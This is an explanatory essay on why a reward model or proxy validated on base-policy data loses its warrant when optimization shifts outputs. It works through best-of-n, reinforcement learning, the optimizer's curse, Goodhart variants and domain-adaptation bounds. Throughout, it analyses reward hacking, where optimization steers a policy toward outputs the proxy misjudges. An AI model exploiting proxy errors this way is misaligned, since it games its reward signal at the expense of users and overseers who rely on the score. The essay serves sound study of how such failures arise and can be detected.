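# Why a proxy validated on past data loses its warrant under covariate shift

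## What does validating a proxy establish, and what is covariate shift?

In machine learning, a proxy is a computable score that stands in for what people actually want, called the true objective. The true objective is usually slow or expensive to measure, and sometimes nobody can measure it on every case. For example, a company that runs a chatbot wants helpful answers, but it cannot pay someone to judge several million answers a day, so it uses a program to score them. Before relying on such a program, developers validate it by testing it on cases where they already have the right verdict. Validation supports a fairly exact mathematical statement about how often the proxy is right, but only for the kind of cases tested. Developers then often apply the proxy to other kinds of cases, and statisticians call the simplest form of this change covariate shift.

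A reward model, for example, is a proxy learned from judgements of a model's outputs. To build one, developers sample pairs of answers to the same prompt from a language model and ask people which answer is better. They then train a second model to score answers so that the preferred one in each pair tends to get the higher score. They keep some of the labelled pairs, say 2,000, out of training. After training, they run the reward model on these held-out pairs and report its accuracy, the fraction of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher.

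Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split of data into training and test parts as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. The trick gained its standing partly because of a funding problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recount how DARPA, the US defence research agency, had spent years funding research that made grand promises about translation and object recognition, but could not tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it switched to narrow, well-defined problems with public training data, and scored entries on data their builders had not seen.

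### What the held-out score certifies

The observed accuracy is an average over the pairs in the held-out set. It is used to estimate the accuracy the reward model would have on an unlimited supply of pairs from the same population. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for using it this way: the evaluation data must be independent of the model, the examples must be drawn independently from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

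How many is enough follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded, independent quantities. Write A for the true accuracy, Â for the observed one and n for the number of held-out pairs. Each pair contributes a 1 or a 0, and the inequality then reads

P(|Â − A| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and n to 2,000 gives t = √(ln 40 / 4,000), or about 0.03. So if the reward model orders 1,500 of the 2,000 pairs correctly, its true accuracy lies between 72% and 78% with 95% confidence. Four times as many pairs would halve the margin. The formula does not depend on the reward model's size, the subject of the answers, or how the training went. People trust held-out scores as much as they do because the formula gives this much assurance from so little information.

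This margin depends on the conditions being met. Suppose the 2,000 pairs come from only 100 prompts. Pairs that share a prompt resemble each other, so they amount to fewer than 2,000 independent draws and the correct margin is wider. Or suppose the developers train 1,000 candidate reward models and keep whichever does best on the held-out pairs. Its score is then partly due to luck. If they fixed all the candidates beforehand, they can correct for this by requiring the inequality to hold for all 1,000 at once, which widens the margin from 3 points to about 5. If they keep adjusting the reward model in response to its held-out score, that correction is no longer valid, because the later candidates depend on the examples used to test them.

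The accuracy figure measures agreement with the people who labelled the pairs, and their preferences may not match the true objective, though the rest of this discussion assumes the labels are correct. It also counts every wrongly ordered pair as one error, whether the pair was a near-tie or the mistake was disastrous. Finally, it is an average. A reward model could score 75% by being right three times in four on every sort of pair, or by always being right on three quarters of the pairs and always wrong on the rest. The difference hardly matters for new pairs from the same distribution, but it starts to matter once the mix of pairs changes.

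### Measuring how far the outputs have moved

The distribution of outputs on which developers trained and validated the proxy is the source distribution. The distribution of outputs on which somebody then relies on the proxy is the target distribution. For a reward model the source is often the base policy, meaning the language model as it was before anyone optimized it against the reward model. (Strictly, an "output" here is an answer together with its prompt.)

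In a toy case, every answer is either short or long. Under the source distribution, 90% of answers are short and 10% are long. Under the target distribution, half are short and half are long.

The density ratio of an output is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the source. The ratio is 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, for short answers and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for long ones. If the two answers in a pair are drawn independently, their ratios multiply, so pairs of long answers go from 1% of all pairs under the source to 25% under the target, a ratio of 25.

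The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives non-zero probability. If the source model's support contained only short answers, the ratio for long answers would have a zero denominator. Theorists often rule this out by requiring that any output possible under the target also be possible under the source. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) calls this a common strengthening of the covariate shift assumption, and notes that one can always satisfy it by giving a very small weight to every point that had none. Language models tend to satisfy it in this trivial way, since most give nearly every string of text some tiny probability. In his lecture slides *Domain Adaptation*, Mohri instead singles out the case in which the source's support lies inside the target's, which allows target outputs the source could never have produced.

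Two measures each summarize the density ratios as a single distance between the source and target distributions. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the target distribution. In the toy case it is 0.5·ln(0.56) + 0.5·ln(5), or about 0.51. It is zero when the two distributions coincide, and it is not symmetric, so swapping source and target in the toy case gives a different value, 0.37. The chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio over the target distribution, minus one. In the toy case it is 0.5·0.56 + 0.5·5 − 1, or about 1.78.

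The KL and chi-squared divergences seem to describe this example similarly, but they differ sharply when the target favours something very rare under the source. Suppose one answer in a million has some feature under the source, and one in a hundred has it under the target. The density ratio for such answers is 10,000. KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 9.2, and comes to only 0.08, less than a sixth of its value in the first example. The chi-squared divergence is about 100. Which measure is more useful depends on the question, but for validation chi-squared seems more relevant. A held-out set of 2,000 pairs contains 4,000 answers, and there is a 99.6% chance that none of them has the feature. In that case, the reward model could misjudge every such answer without affecting its reported accuracy.

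### Covariate shift

In statistics, a covariate is an input variable, the x from which one predicts y. The 2009 collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues) uses "covariate shift" to mean that the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of y given x stays the same. For a reward model, x is a pair of answers and y is the verdict on which is better. The mix of pairs changes, but any particular pair would get the same verdict as before (or, if people disagree about it, would split them in the same proportions).

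Amos Storkey's chapter for Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues uses lung cancer as an example of covariate shift. Let x be a person's recent smoking habits and y whether that person has lung cancer five years later. A public smoking ban changes how common each set of habits is, but not the risk that goes with it, if one ignores effects such as passive smoking, as Storkey says he does.

A change in the labelling rule is different from covariate shift. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with email. When a spam filter trained on one user's mailbox is applied to another's, the messages differ, but the task is still to detect spam. If the filter is instead used to detect hoaxes in the first mailbox, the messages are the same but the right answers have changed. The reward-model version of this second case would be a company telling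 its labellers to start marking down flattery. Every old pair that was decided by flattery would then have an obsolete label, and it would be unsurprising if a reward model trained on those labels disagreed with the new ones. Both kinds of change can happen together in practice, but separating them makes it possible to ask how much damage covariate shift can do alone.

The term "covariate shift" goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). Shimodaira seems to have soon become dissatisfied with it. In the closing chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, he recalls being asked at a workshop in Tokyo why people called it covariate shift. He answered that he had thought of the term for a paper title, and concluded from the question that his attempt to indicate the context had failed. He adds that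 statisticians had long known the general problem as selection bias, of which covariate shift is a special case.

Shimodaira's original problem came from surveys and experiments, not optimization. In a sample survey, researchers observe only the people selected by the sampling scheme but draw conclusions about the whole population. In a designed experiment, the experimenter picks the inputs. Either way, the observed x's have a different distribution from the x's that matter. Shimodaira asked how to fit a model under these conditions when it is misspecified, meaning too simple to express the true relation between x and y.

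Shimodaira and Takafumi Kanamori work through an example in the 2009 collection. The true relationship is y = −x + x³ plus noise. The analyst fits a straight line to 100 observations whose x-values scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Future x-values will scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The cubic term pulls the curve upward where the past data lie, so the best straight line there has a slope of 0.5. The curve mostly falls where the predictions are needed, and the best straight line there has a slope of about −0.73. An analyst who fits the past data well therefore gets the direction of the effect wrong for the future, even though the relationship between x and y stays the same. Shimodaira's remedy was to weight each past observation by its density ratio.

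The problem would have gone away if the analyst had fitted a cubic. Shimodaira shows that with a correctly specified model and plenty of data, ordinary unweighted fitting is the best choice and the shift can be ignored. Tian (2024) explains why in a set of university slides. At any single input, the expected loss of a wrong model exceeds that of the true model by a KL divergence, which is never negative. The true model therefore does at least as well as its rivals at every input, so changing the distribution of inputs cannot put a rival ahead of it. A proxy that was right about every output would likewise be immune to covariate shift. But real reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons, and a held-out accuracy of 75% means that one in four of the model's verdicts on the held-out comparisons is wrong.

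Covariate shift is a favourable case for a proxy because it assumes that the truth about each output, the labellers' judgments and the task all stay the same. Shai Ben-David, in his chapter for Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, points out that a fixed predictor can then have a larger error on the target than on the source only because the target puts more weight on points where the predictor errs a lot. In the example of short and long answers, an automated evaluator that wrongly passes or fails 5% of short answers and 40% of long ones would have an error rate of 8.5% under the source distribution and 22.5% under the target distribution. The evaluator and the truth about every answer are unchanged, so all of the extra error comes from the larger share of long answers.

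If the target contained only short answers, the error would instead fall to 5%, and the old validation score would have been too pessimistic. Covariate shift can therefore help or hurt a proxy, and there is no particular reason to expect a smoking ban or a survey design to favor the inputs a predictor handles badly. Sometimes people cause the shift on purpose. In active learning, which Kanamori and Shimodaira also treat, the experimenter picks unusual inputs because their labels will be especially informative.

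Optimizing against a proxy resembles active learning in that the inputs are chosen deliberately, but nobody labels them afterward. In best-of-n selection, for example, a system draws n answers from the base policy and gives users the one the reward model scores highest, without any person having compared it with the others. The target distribution now depends on the reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones. The developers' validation result of 75%, give or take 3 points, still holds for pairs drawn from the base policy, but it may not hold for outputs selected using the proxy's own scores.

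## How does optimizing a proxy move outputs to where it is wrong?

Suppose the true quality of a language model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a proxy score equals that quality for all but one answer in every 1,000. Those exceptions are worthless, with a true quality of 0, but the proxy gives them a score of 1, perhaps because they contain a phrase that the reward model learned to associate with good work. Optimization changes how often users see each kind of answer but not how good any answer is, so this is pure covariate shift.

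This proxy is excellent by the usual measures. Its mean squared error is 0.001, because it is off by 1 on one answer in 1,000 and exactly right on the rest. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.994 with the true qualities (each has a variance of about 0.0835, and their covariance is about 0.0830). Given two random answers, it ranks them correctly 99.8% of the time. A developer who checks it on 1,000 labelled answers from the base policy has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of finding no errors.

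### Best-of-n with a nearly perfect proxy

Now let the system draw n answers and return the one with the highest score. Ordinary answers score below 1, so a worthless answer beats all of them. The system therefore returns a worthless answer whenever the n draws include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n. If the draws include none, the proxy is right about all of them and the system returns the best. The best of n values spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages n/(n+1). Putting the two cases together,

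expected true quality = 0.999^n · n/(n+1).

| n | Chance of returning a worthless answer | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 1 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | almost 1 | almost 0 |

The first few draws help a lot, but as n/(n+1) approaches 1, an extra draw adds only about 1/n² to the quality while still adding about 0.001 to the risk of a worthless answer. The gain and the risk balance when n(n+1) is about 1,000, so quality peaks at around n = 31. For any small fraction ε of worthless answers, the peak is near n = 1/√ε, so making worthless answers 100 times rarer would raise the peak n only 10 times. Beyond about n = 690, users would be better off with a random answer.

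The average proxy score keeps rising even after the true objective starts to fall, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. This later stage is called overoptimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where true reward starts to fall the hacking threshold. In the three other cases it lists, true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls first and then recovers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n's performance can degrade past a threshold when the proxy's squared error is known only on the base policy's outputs.

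The example is extreme in that the worthless answers get the highest possible score. If the proxy gave them 0.5 instead, the squared error would be smaller but not zero, and best-of-100 would almost never return one, because some ordinary answer would nearly always score higher. Selection favours answers that the proxy overestimates, especially those it scores near the top of the scale. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same tendency in systems that choose robot actions, where adding candidates makes selection increasingly favour those whose predicted scores are too high.

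Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which part of the score distribution matters for best-of-n. They rank all possible answers to a prompt by proxy score, with u as an answer's position from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The position of the answer that best-of-n returns has density n·u^(n−1). At n = 64, about half of the returned answers come from the top 1% of scores, so a flaw confined to that 1% can make about half of the returned answers bad while hardly changing the proxy's average accuracy. In the real candidate pools that Gui and colleagues examined, failures at the top were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation.

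### The limit on how far best-of-n can go

Best-of-n can only return an answer that is among its n draws. If the base policy produces an answer with probability p, the chance of drawing it at least once is at most n·p. So whatever the proxy, best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. In the running example at n = 1,000, worthless answers become about 632 times as common, below the limit of 1,000.

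*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of best-of-n outputs when no two answers have the same score. Let F be the probability that a random answer scores no higher than a given answer, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns the given answer with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. The answer's original probability is F − F⁻, so it again follows that best-of-n returns the answer with at most n times its original probability.

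The same reasoning limits the KL divergence from the base policy. If scores are continuous, an answer at position u has a density ratio of n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the returned answers gives

KL = log n − (n−1)/n,

with natural logarithms. That is about 1.4 at n = 10 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact for language models, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is very unlikely, which is plausible for long answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*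 (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to infinite sets of outputs and to some proxies that give several outputs the same score.

Mroueh also bounds the chi-squared divergence by (n−1)²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2. Between n = 10 and n = 1,000, this bound rises from about 4 to about 500, while the KL bound rises only from 1.4 to 5.9. Over the same range, the chance of a worthless answer in the running example rises from 1% to 63%. A developer who tracked only KL could easily think the outputs had moved only moderately.

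### Reinforcement learning and other searches

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and no fixed number of draws limits how far the policy can move from where it started. In the usual setup for language models, developers maximize the average proxy score minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues note that the best policy under this rule multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

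With β = 0.1, this policy returns a worthless answer about 1% of the time in the running example, which happens to match best-of-10. If the proxy gave worthless answers a score of 2 instead of 1, best-of-10 would behave as before, because it uses only the order of the scores. The reinforcement learning optimum, however, would return worthless answers 99.5% of the time. Moving nearly all its probability onto answers that started at one in a thousand incurs a penalty of about 0.1 × log 1,000, or 0.69, which is less than the gain in score. The only limit on the density ratio here is that a probability cannot exceed 1. That allows a 1,000-fold increase in this example and a million-fold increase for an error that starts at one in a million.

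Developers train in steps and may stop well before the optimum, but each step starts from the policy the previous one produced, so the changes compound. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps, whereas for best-of-n sampling it grows only with the logarithm of n.

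Optimization compounds when best-of-n is repeated. Suppose developers retrain a model to reproduce its own best-of-10 answers, and the retraining succeeds perfectly. Applying best-of-10 to the new model then gives the same result as applying best-of-100 to the original, even though the developers never draw more than ten answers at a time. A third round gives best-of-1,000, at which point 63% of the answers in the running example are worthless. After a fourth round, nearly all of them are.

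Gao and colleagues advise against comparing reinforcement learning and best-of-n by how much KL each one uses. Training can increase KL through changes unrelated to the proxy, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n both to improve the outputs and to overoptimize them.

Some searches reach outputs that the base policy could never produce. Evolutionary search, for example, makes new candidates by altering the winners of the previous round, and after enough rounds the candidates may fall outside the base policy's support. A validation set drawn from the base policy cannot contain any of these outputs, however large it is. A language model's support covers nearly every string, but an output with a probability of one in 10^50 will, in practice, never appear in a validation set either.

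### Labelling before the search and after it

Suppose developers want to be 95% confident that best-of-1,000 will return a worthless answer at most 5% of the time. Let p be the fraction of worthless answers under the base policy. The requirement is

1 − (1 − p)^1,000 ≤ 0.05,

which means that p can be at most about 0.000051, or one in 19,500. The developers could try to establish this before running any search, by labelling random answers from the base policy. If they label m answers and all of them are fine, they can rule out a larger p with 95% confidence once (1 − p)^m falls to 0.05. This takes about 58,400 labels, or 60,000 in round numbers, without a single bad answer among them.

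Alternatively, the developers could run best-of-1,000 on a sample of prompts and label only the winners. If 59 winners in a row are fine, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of winners are worthless, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. This approach needs about a thousandth of the labels because a worthless answer always wins when it is present. A good winner therefore means that all 1,000 draws behind it were free of worthless answers, so the 59 labels cover 59,000 draws. The developers still have to generate and score all those draws, but that requires no human judgement.

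Labelling winners also finds the problem faster than labelling random answers. If one answer in 1,000 is worthless, three labelled winners of best-of-1,000 will include at least one worthless answer 95% of the time. Matching that rate with random answers would take about 3,000 labels.

But labels on winners validate the proxy only for the amount of optimization that produced those winners. If the developers later switch to best-of-10,000, the same 59 good winners guarantee only that at most 40% of the new winners are worthless. For best-of-100,000, that limit rises to 99.4%, so nearly all the winners could be worthless. Gui and colleagues prove a more general version. If two proxies lead to the same true quality everywhere except in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-n results will barely differ until n reaches about 1/δ. Gui and colleagues advise developers never to extrapolate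 a rising quality curve beyond the largest number of candidates tested.

In Gui and colleagues' procedure, developers label a pool of candidates and compare the true quality of the top-ranked ones with the pool's average. If the top-ranked ones are worse, they use the same labels to choose a maximum n, then check on separate data that the maximum helps. This seems a sensible use of labels, but it requires a true verdict for each candidate, which is easier to get for mathematics and code than for helpfulness.

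### Selection on noise

A selected output can be worse than its proxy score suggests even when the proxy is no less accurate at high scores. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of three projects that are each worth zero. The estimates are correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. If the analyst picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate averages 0.85, but the project is still worth 0. With ten projects, the average overestimate grows to 1.54. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

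Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that the optimizer's curse holds generally by comparing the project the analyst picked with the one that is truly best. The picked project has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large as the best project's. The best project's estimate is right on average, so the picked project's overestimate must average zero or more.

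The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ, though less than the original paper indicated. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler first reported an average disappointment of 0.22 in this case. Their published correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in the simulation and raised the figure to 0.54.

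In these examples, the analyst is still right to pick the highest estimate and errs only in believing it. To correct for this, Smith and Winkler combine each estimate with a prior expectation of what such a project is worth, which pulls extreme estimates toward ordinary values. Ben-Haim points out that it is hard to know where to get the prior.

The same thing happens when people optimize a proxy made up of the true objective plus noise. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call it regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues give the formula for the case where the true value X and the noise Z are independent and both normally distributed. Write x̂ for the proxy score, which is the sum of X and Z. Then

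E[X | x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise has a third of the variance of the true value, the fraction at the end is 3/4. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true value 1.5 points above average. Because the fraction is always positive, choosing answers with higher scores always raises the expected true value, though by less than the scores rise.

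How much best-of-n selection improves true quality depends on the shape of the noise in the proxy. Gui and colleagues consider true qualities that have a maximum, with independent noise added. If the noise is normal, the true quality of the selected answer approaches the maximum as n grows. Under Laplace noise, which has more frequent extreme values, it levels off below the maximum. If the noise has even heavier tails, as with a Student t distribution, true quality eventually returns to the average of unselected answers. This is because a large error is almost as likely to give an extreme score to a poor answer as to a good one, so the score is weak evidence of quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values.

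Normal noise can also cause harm if bad answers have more of it. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions with right and wrong answers, where the scores in each group are normally distributed. Suppose the right answers have the higher average score but the wrong ones have the larger spread. Then best-of-n improves at first and later gets worse. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

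n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ is an average score, σ is a standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Yano and colleagues offer this as a rough scale, and it need not be the exact point where accuracy peaks.

The value of n* is very sensitive to the spreads of the scores. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, n* is about 3,000. If that standard deviation is 1.5, n* is about 7. A held-out accuracy test on pairs of right and wrong answers measures how often the right one scores higher, which is 73% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, so a developer with 2,000 held-out pairs could barely tell the two reward models apart.

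### Failure in a new region

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term extremal Goodhart for cases where selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. They describe two ways this happens. First, people fit a model that is too simple, such as a low-degree polynomial, to a range where the missing terms hardly matter, and selection then moves outputs to a range where those terms matter. Shimodaira's straight line through a cubic curve fails for the same reason, although no optimization was involved. Second, the relationship itself changes at some boundary. For instance, a wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed it was built for and read too low beyond that.

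Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model may learn to reward length without limit, although extra length eventually stops helping. They mention that in other experiments their optimized models produced very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

The running example is an extreme case of extremal Goodhart. Below a score of 1, higher-scoring answers are always better, but answers that score 1 are worthless. If the developers knew this, they could discard every answer that scored 1, and best-of-n would become perfectly reliable. Under normal noise, discarding the top-scoring answer would be a mistake, because it is still expected to be the best.

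It is hard to tell from the results alone whether the cause is noise or a change in the relationship between proxy and goal. Gao and colleagues observed true reward rising and then falling, and reasoned that normally distributed noise alone could not produce this. They expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause, but allowed that noise with a different distribution might also contribute. The later results on heavy tails make that more plausible, since independent heavy-tailed noise can make quality rise and then fall even if the relationship stays the same. To distinguish the two causes, someone would have to check whether the selected outputs share a recognizable flaw.

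(Manheim and Garrabrant have two further categories. Causal Goodhart involves intervening on something that affects the metric or the goal, and adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different aims.)

### Reusing one validation set

When developers pick the proxy that does best on a validation set, luck can strongly affect its score even if there are few candidates. Suppose each of five proxies wrongly gives a top score to one in 1,000 answers, and developers test them all on the same 1,000 labelled answers. Each proxy has a 37% chance of making no errors on the test. If their errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one proxy makes none. The developers will choose that one, although it is no better than the other four.

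This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to proxies instead of projects. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) study the general statistical problem in *Inference on Winners*. Their examples include the best policy in a randomized trial and the investment strategy with the best past returns. The usual estimate for the winner is biased and the usual confidence interval is unreliable, so they construct estimates and intervals that remain valid after selection.

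Fresh labels from the base policy also solve this problem, because the developers didn't use them to choose the proxy. With enough of them, the developers would learn that the proxy is wrong on one answer in 1,000. That error rate would be accurate for the base policy, but best-of-1,000 with the same proxy would still return a worthless answer 63% of the time.

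## How much can a proxy's error grow when the distribution changes?

In the running example, the proxy is wrong about 0.1% of the base policy's answers and 63% of the answers that best-of-1,000 returns. Calculating the second figure requires knowing which answers the proxy gets wrong, which real developers don't know. They do know roughly how often the proxy errs on old outputs, and they can sometimes measure how much the distribution of outputs has changed. Domain adaptation, the part of learning theory that studies predictors used on a different distribution from the one they were trained on, uses this kind of information to derive upper bounds on the new error.

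### Total variation

The simplest bounds concern an evaluator h that passes or fails each output. Write ε_S(h) for the fraction of outputs it misjudges under the source distribution S, and ε_T(h) for the fraction it misjudges under the target distribution T. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, start with

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(S, T) + labelling difference.

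The labelling difference measures how much the correct verdicts themselves have changed, so it is zero under covariate shift. The middle term, d₁, is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one set of outputs under S and T.

The proof is short under covariate shift. Let B be the set of outputs that h misjudges. The evaluator and the correct verdicts stay the same, so B does too. The old error is the probability of B under S, and the new error is its probability under T. These can differ by at most the total variation distance between S and T, which is half of d₁. Feng and Tian (2024) use this form of the bound in *Lecture 2*.

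The evaluator that misjudged 5% of short answers and 40% of long ones had an error of 8.5% when 10% of the answers were long, and 22.5% when half were. If nothing else about the answers changed, the total variation distance is 0.4 and the bound on the new error is 48.5%, more than twice the actual figure. But an evaluator that was right about every short answer and wrong about every long one would have gone from 10% to 50%, the full 40-point increase the bound allows. So the bound can't be tightened without knowing more about where the evaluator errs.

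Ben-David and colleagues point out that d₁ cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Suppose developers draw 2,000 long answers from a model, then another 2,000 from the same model. Probably no answer appears in both samples. The set of the second 2,000 answers then has a frequency of 0 in the first sample and 1 in the second, so the samples look as different as possible, even though they come from the same distribution. This happens because the definition of d₁ allows any set, including one that just lists the answers in a sample.

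Developers who optimize a language model can usually compute an answer's probability under both the old model and the new one, which lets them estimate the total variation distance between the two. If w is the new probability divided by the old one, the distance equals the average of 1 − 1/w over the new model's answers, with negative values counted as zero. Every term lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality a few thousand sampled answers are enough for a good estimate.

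The distance is often too large for the bound to be useful. For best-of-n, a formula from Mroueh limits the distance to about 0.70 at n = 10, 0.95 at n = 100 and 0.99 at n = 1,000. If the old error was 0.001, adding 0.70 guarantees only that the new error is at most about 0.70. The same amount would be added for a proxy that was wrong on only one answer in a billion.

### The H-divergence

A second complaint that Ben-David and colleagues make about d₁ is that it is too strict. It counts differences on every possible set of outputs, but an evaluator of limited complexity can only make mistakes on some of those sets. They therefore fix a class H of evaluators, such as all linear classifiers over word counts, and compare S and T only on sets that a member of H can pick out:

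d_H(S, T) = 2 · max over h in H of |P_S(h = 1) − P_T(h = 1)|.

This is the H-divergence. It is never larger than d₁, and we can estimate it from finite samples if H has a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many inputs H can label in every possible way.

The divergence can be estimated by training a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones, which requires no judgments of their quality. The estimate is 2 × (1 − the sum of two error rates), where the error rates are the share of old outputs that the best classifier in H labels new and the share of new outputs that it labels old. It ranges from 0, when that classifier does no better than guessing and its error rates sum to 1, to 2, when it makes no errors. In the example of short and long answers, labeling every long answer new misclassifies 10% of old answers and 50% of new ones, so the divergence is 0.8.

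To bound an evaluator's error, the sets that matter are those on which two evaluators disagree. If the correct verdicts happen to match some member of H, then h's mistakes are exactly the outputs on which h and that member disagree. The collection of all such disagreements is the symmetric difference class, HΔH. The main bound, leaving out sampling error, is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

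Here λ is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single evaluator in H achieves, and h* is the evaluator that achieves it. The λ term accounts for the possibility that no evaluator in H matches the correct verdicts.

The proof gets from the new error to the old one by way of h*. Write ε_T(h, h*) for how often h and h* disagree on new outputs. If h misjudges an output, then either h disagrees with h* about it or h* misjudges it too. This is the triangle inequality for classification error, and it gives

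ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h, h*) + ε_T(h*).

The set on which h and h* disagree belongs to HΔH, so its probability changes by at most half the divergence between S and T:

ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½·d_HΔH(S, T).

On old outputs the triangle inequality applies again, because two evaluators can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong:

ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Substituting each line into the one before leaves the two errors of h*, which add up to λ.

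Using the triangle inequality twice loosens the bound. Feng and Tian note that when the distribution does not change, this bound can be three times the best achievable error, whereas the total variation bound has no such factor. For example, if the best evaluator in H errs 10% of the time, λ is 20% and the bound for that evaluator is 30%.

### What the classifier test can show

Ben-David and colleagues tried the classifier test on Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones by their words and word pairs. They also trained linear classifiers to tell one product type from another, and used the classifiers' accuracy to measure the distance between them. With clothing as the target, training on more distant product types led to more errors. But for books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, so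 the bound allowed an error rate worse than guessing.

They also left out the sampling term, which for m unlabelled examples from each distribution is 4·√((2d·log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), where d is the VC dimension of H and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Their classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601, and they had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type. With natural logarithms, the sampling term is at least 8.9, although the quantity being bounded cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million unlabelled examples from each distribution. They say that they had too little data for meaningful numbers and wanted to illustrate the main principles of the theory on a real problem. The results seem encouraging for that more modest aim.

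The test can also underestimate how far the outputs have moved. A guarantee needs a divergence estimate at least as large as the true divergence, but a trained classifier's estimate is too small whenever a better classifier exists, and finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general. So if a classifier easily separates old outputs from new ones, the outputs have clearly moved, but they may have moved even if it can't.

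### The term that needs new labels

Nobody can calculate λ from old verdicts, because it includes the error of h* on new outputs. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would not need to adapt an old classifier. They ignored λ for the reviews, reasoning that one good classifier probably exists for all of them, since people use the same words to praise different products.

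λ can be large even when the correct verdicts never change. Suppose an answer is good if it has between 200 and 800 words, and H contains only rules of the form "accept anything longer than k words". Old answers are spread evenly between 0 and 500 words. The rule with k = 200 classifies all of them correctly, so it would pass any validation test on old answers. New answers are spread evenly between 500 and 1,500 words, and the same rule accepts all of them, although 70% are too long. No other choice of k gives a smaller combined error, so λ is 0.7. This is another example of extremal Goodhart, in which a reward model learns to reward length from data where longer answers were always better.

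A richer class would include the correct rule and bring λ down to zero. But enlarging H also adds sets to HΔH, so the divergence can grow but not shrink. If H is a class of neural networks that can pick out almost any set of outputs, the divergence approaches d₁, and most of the advantage over the first bound disappears. Modern reward models are usually large language models, so their divergence is probably close to d₁.

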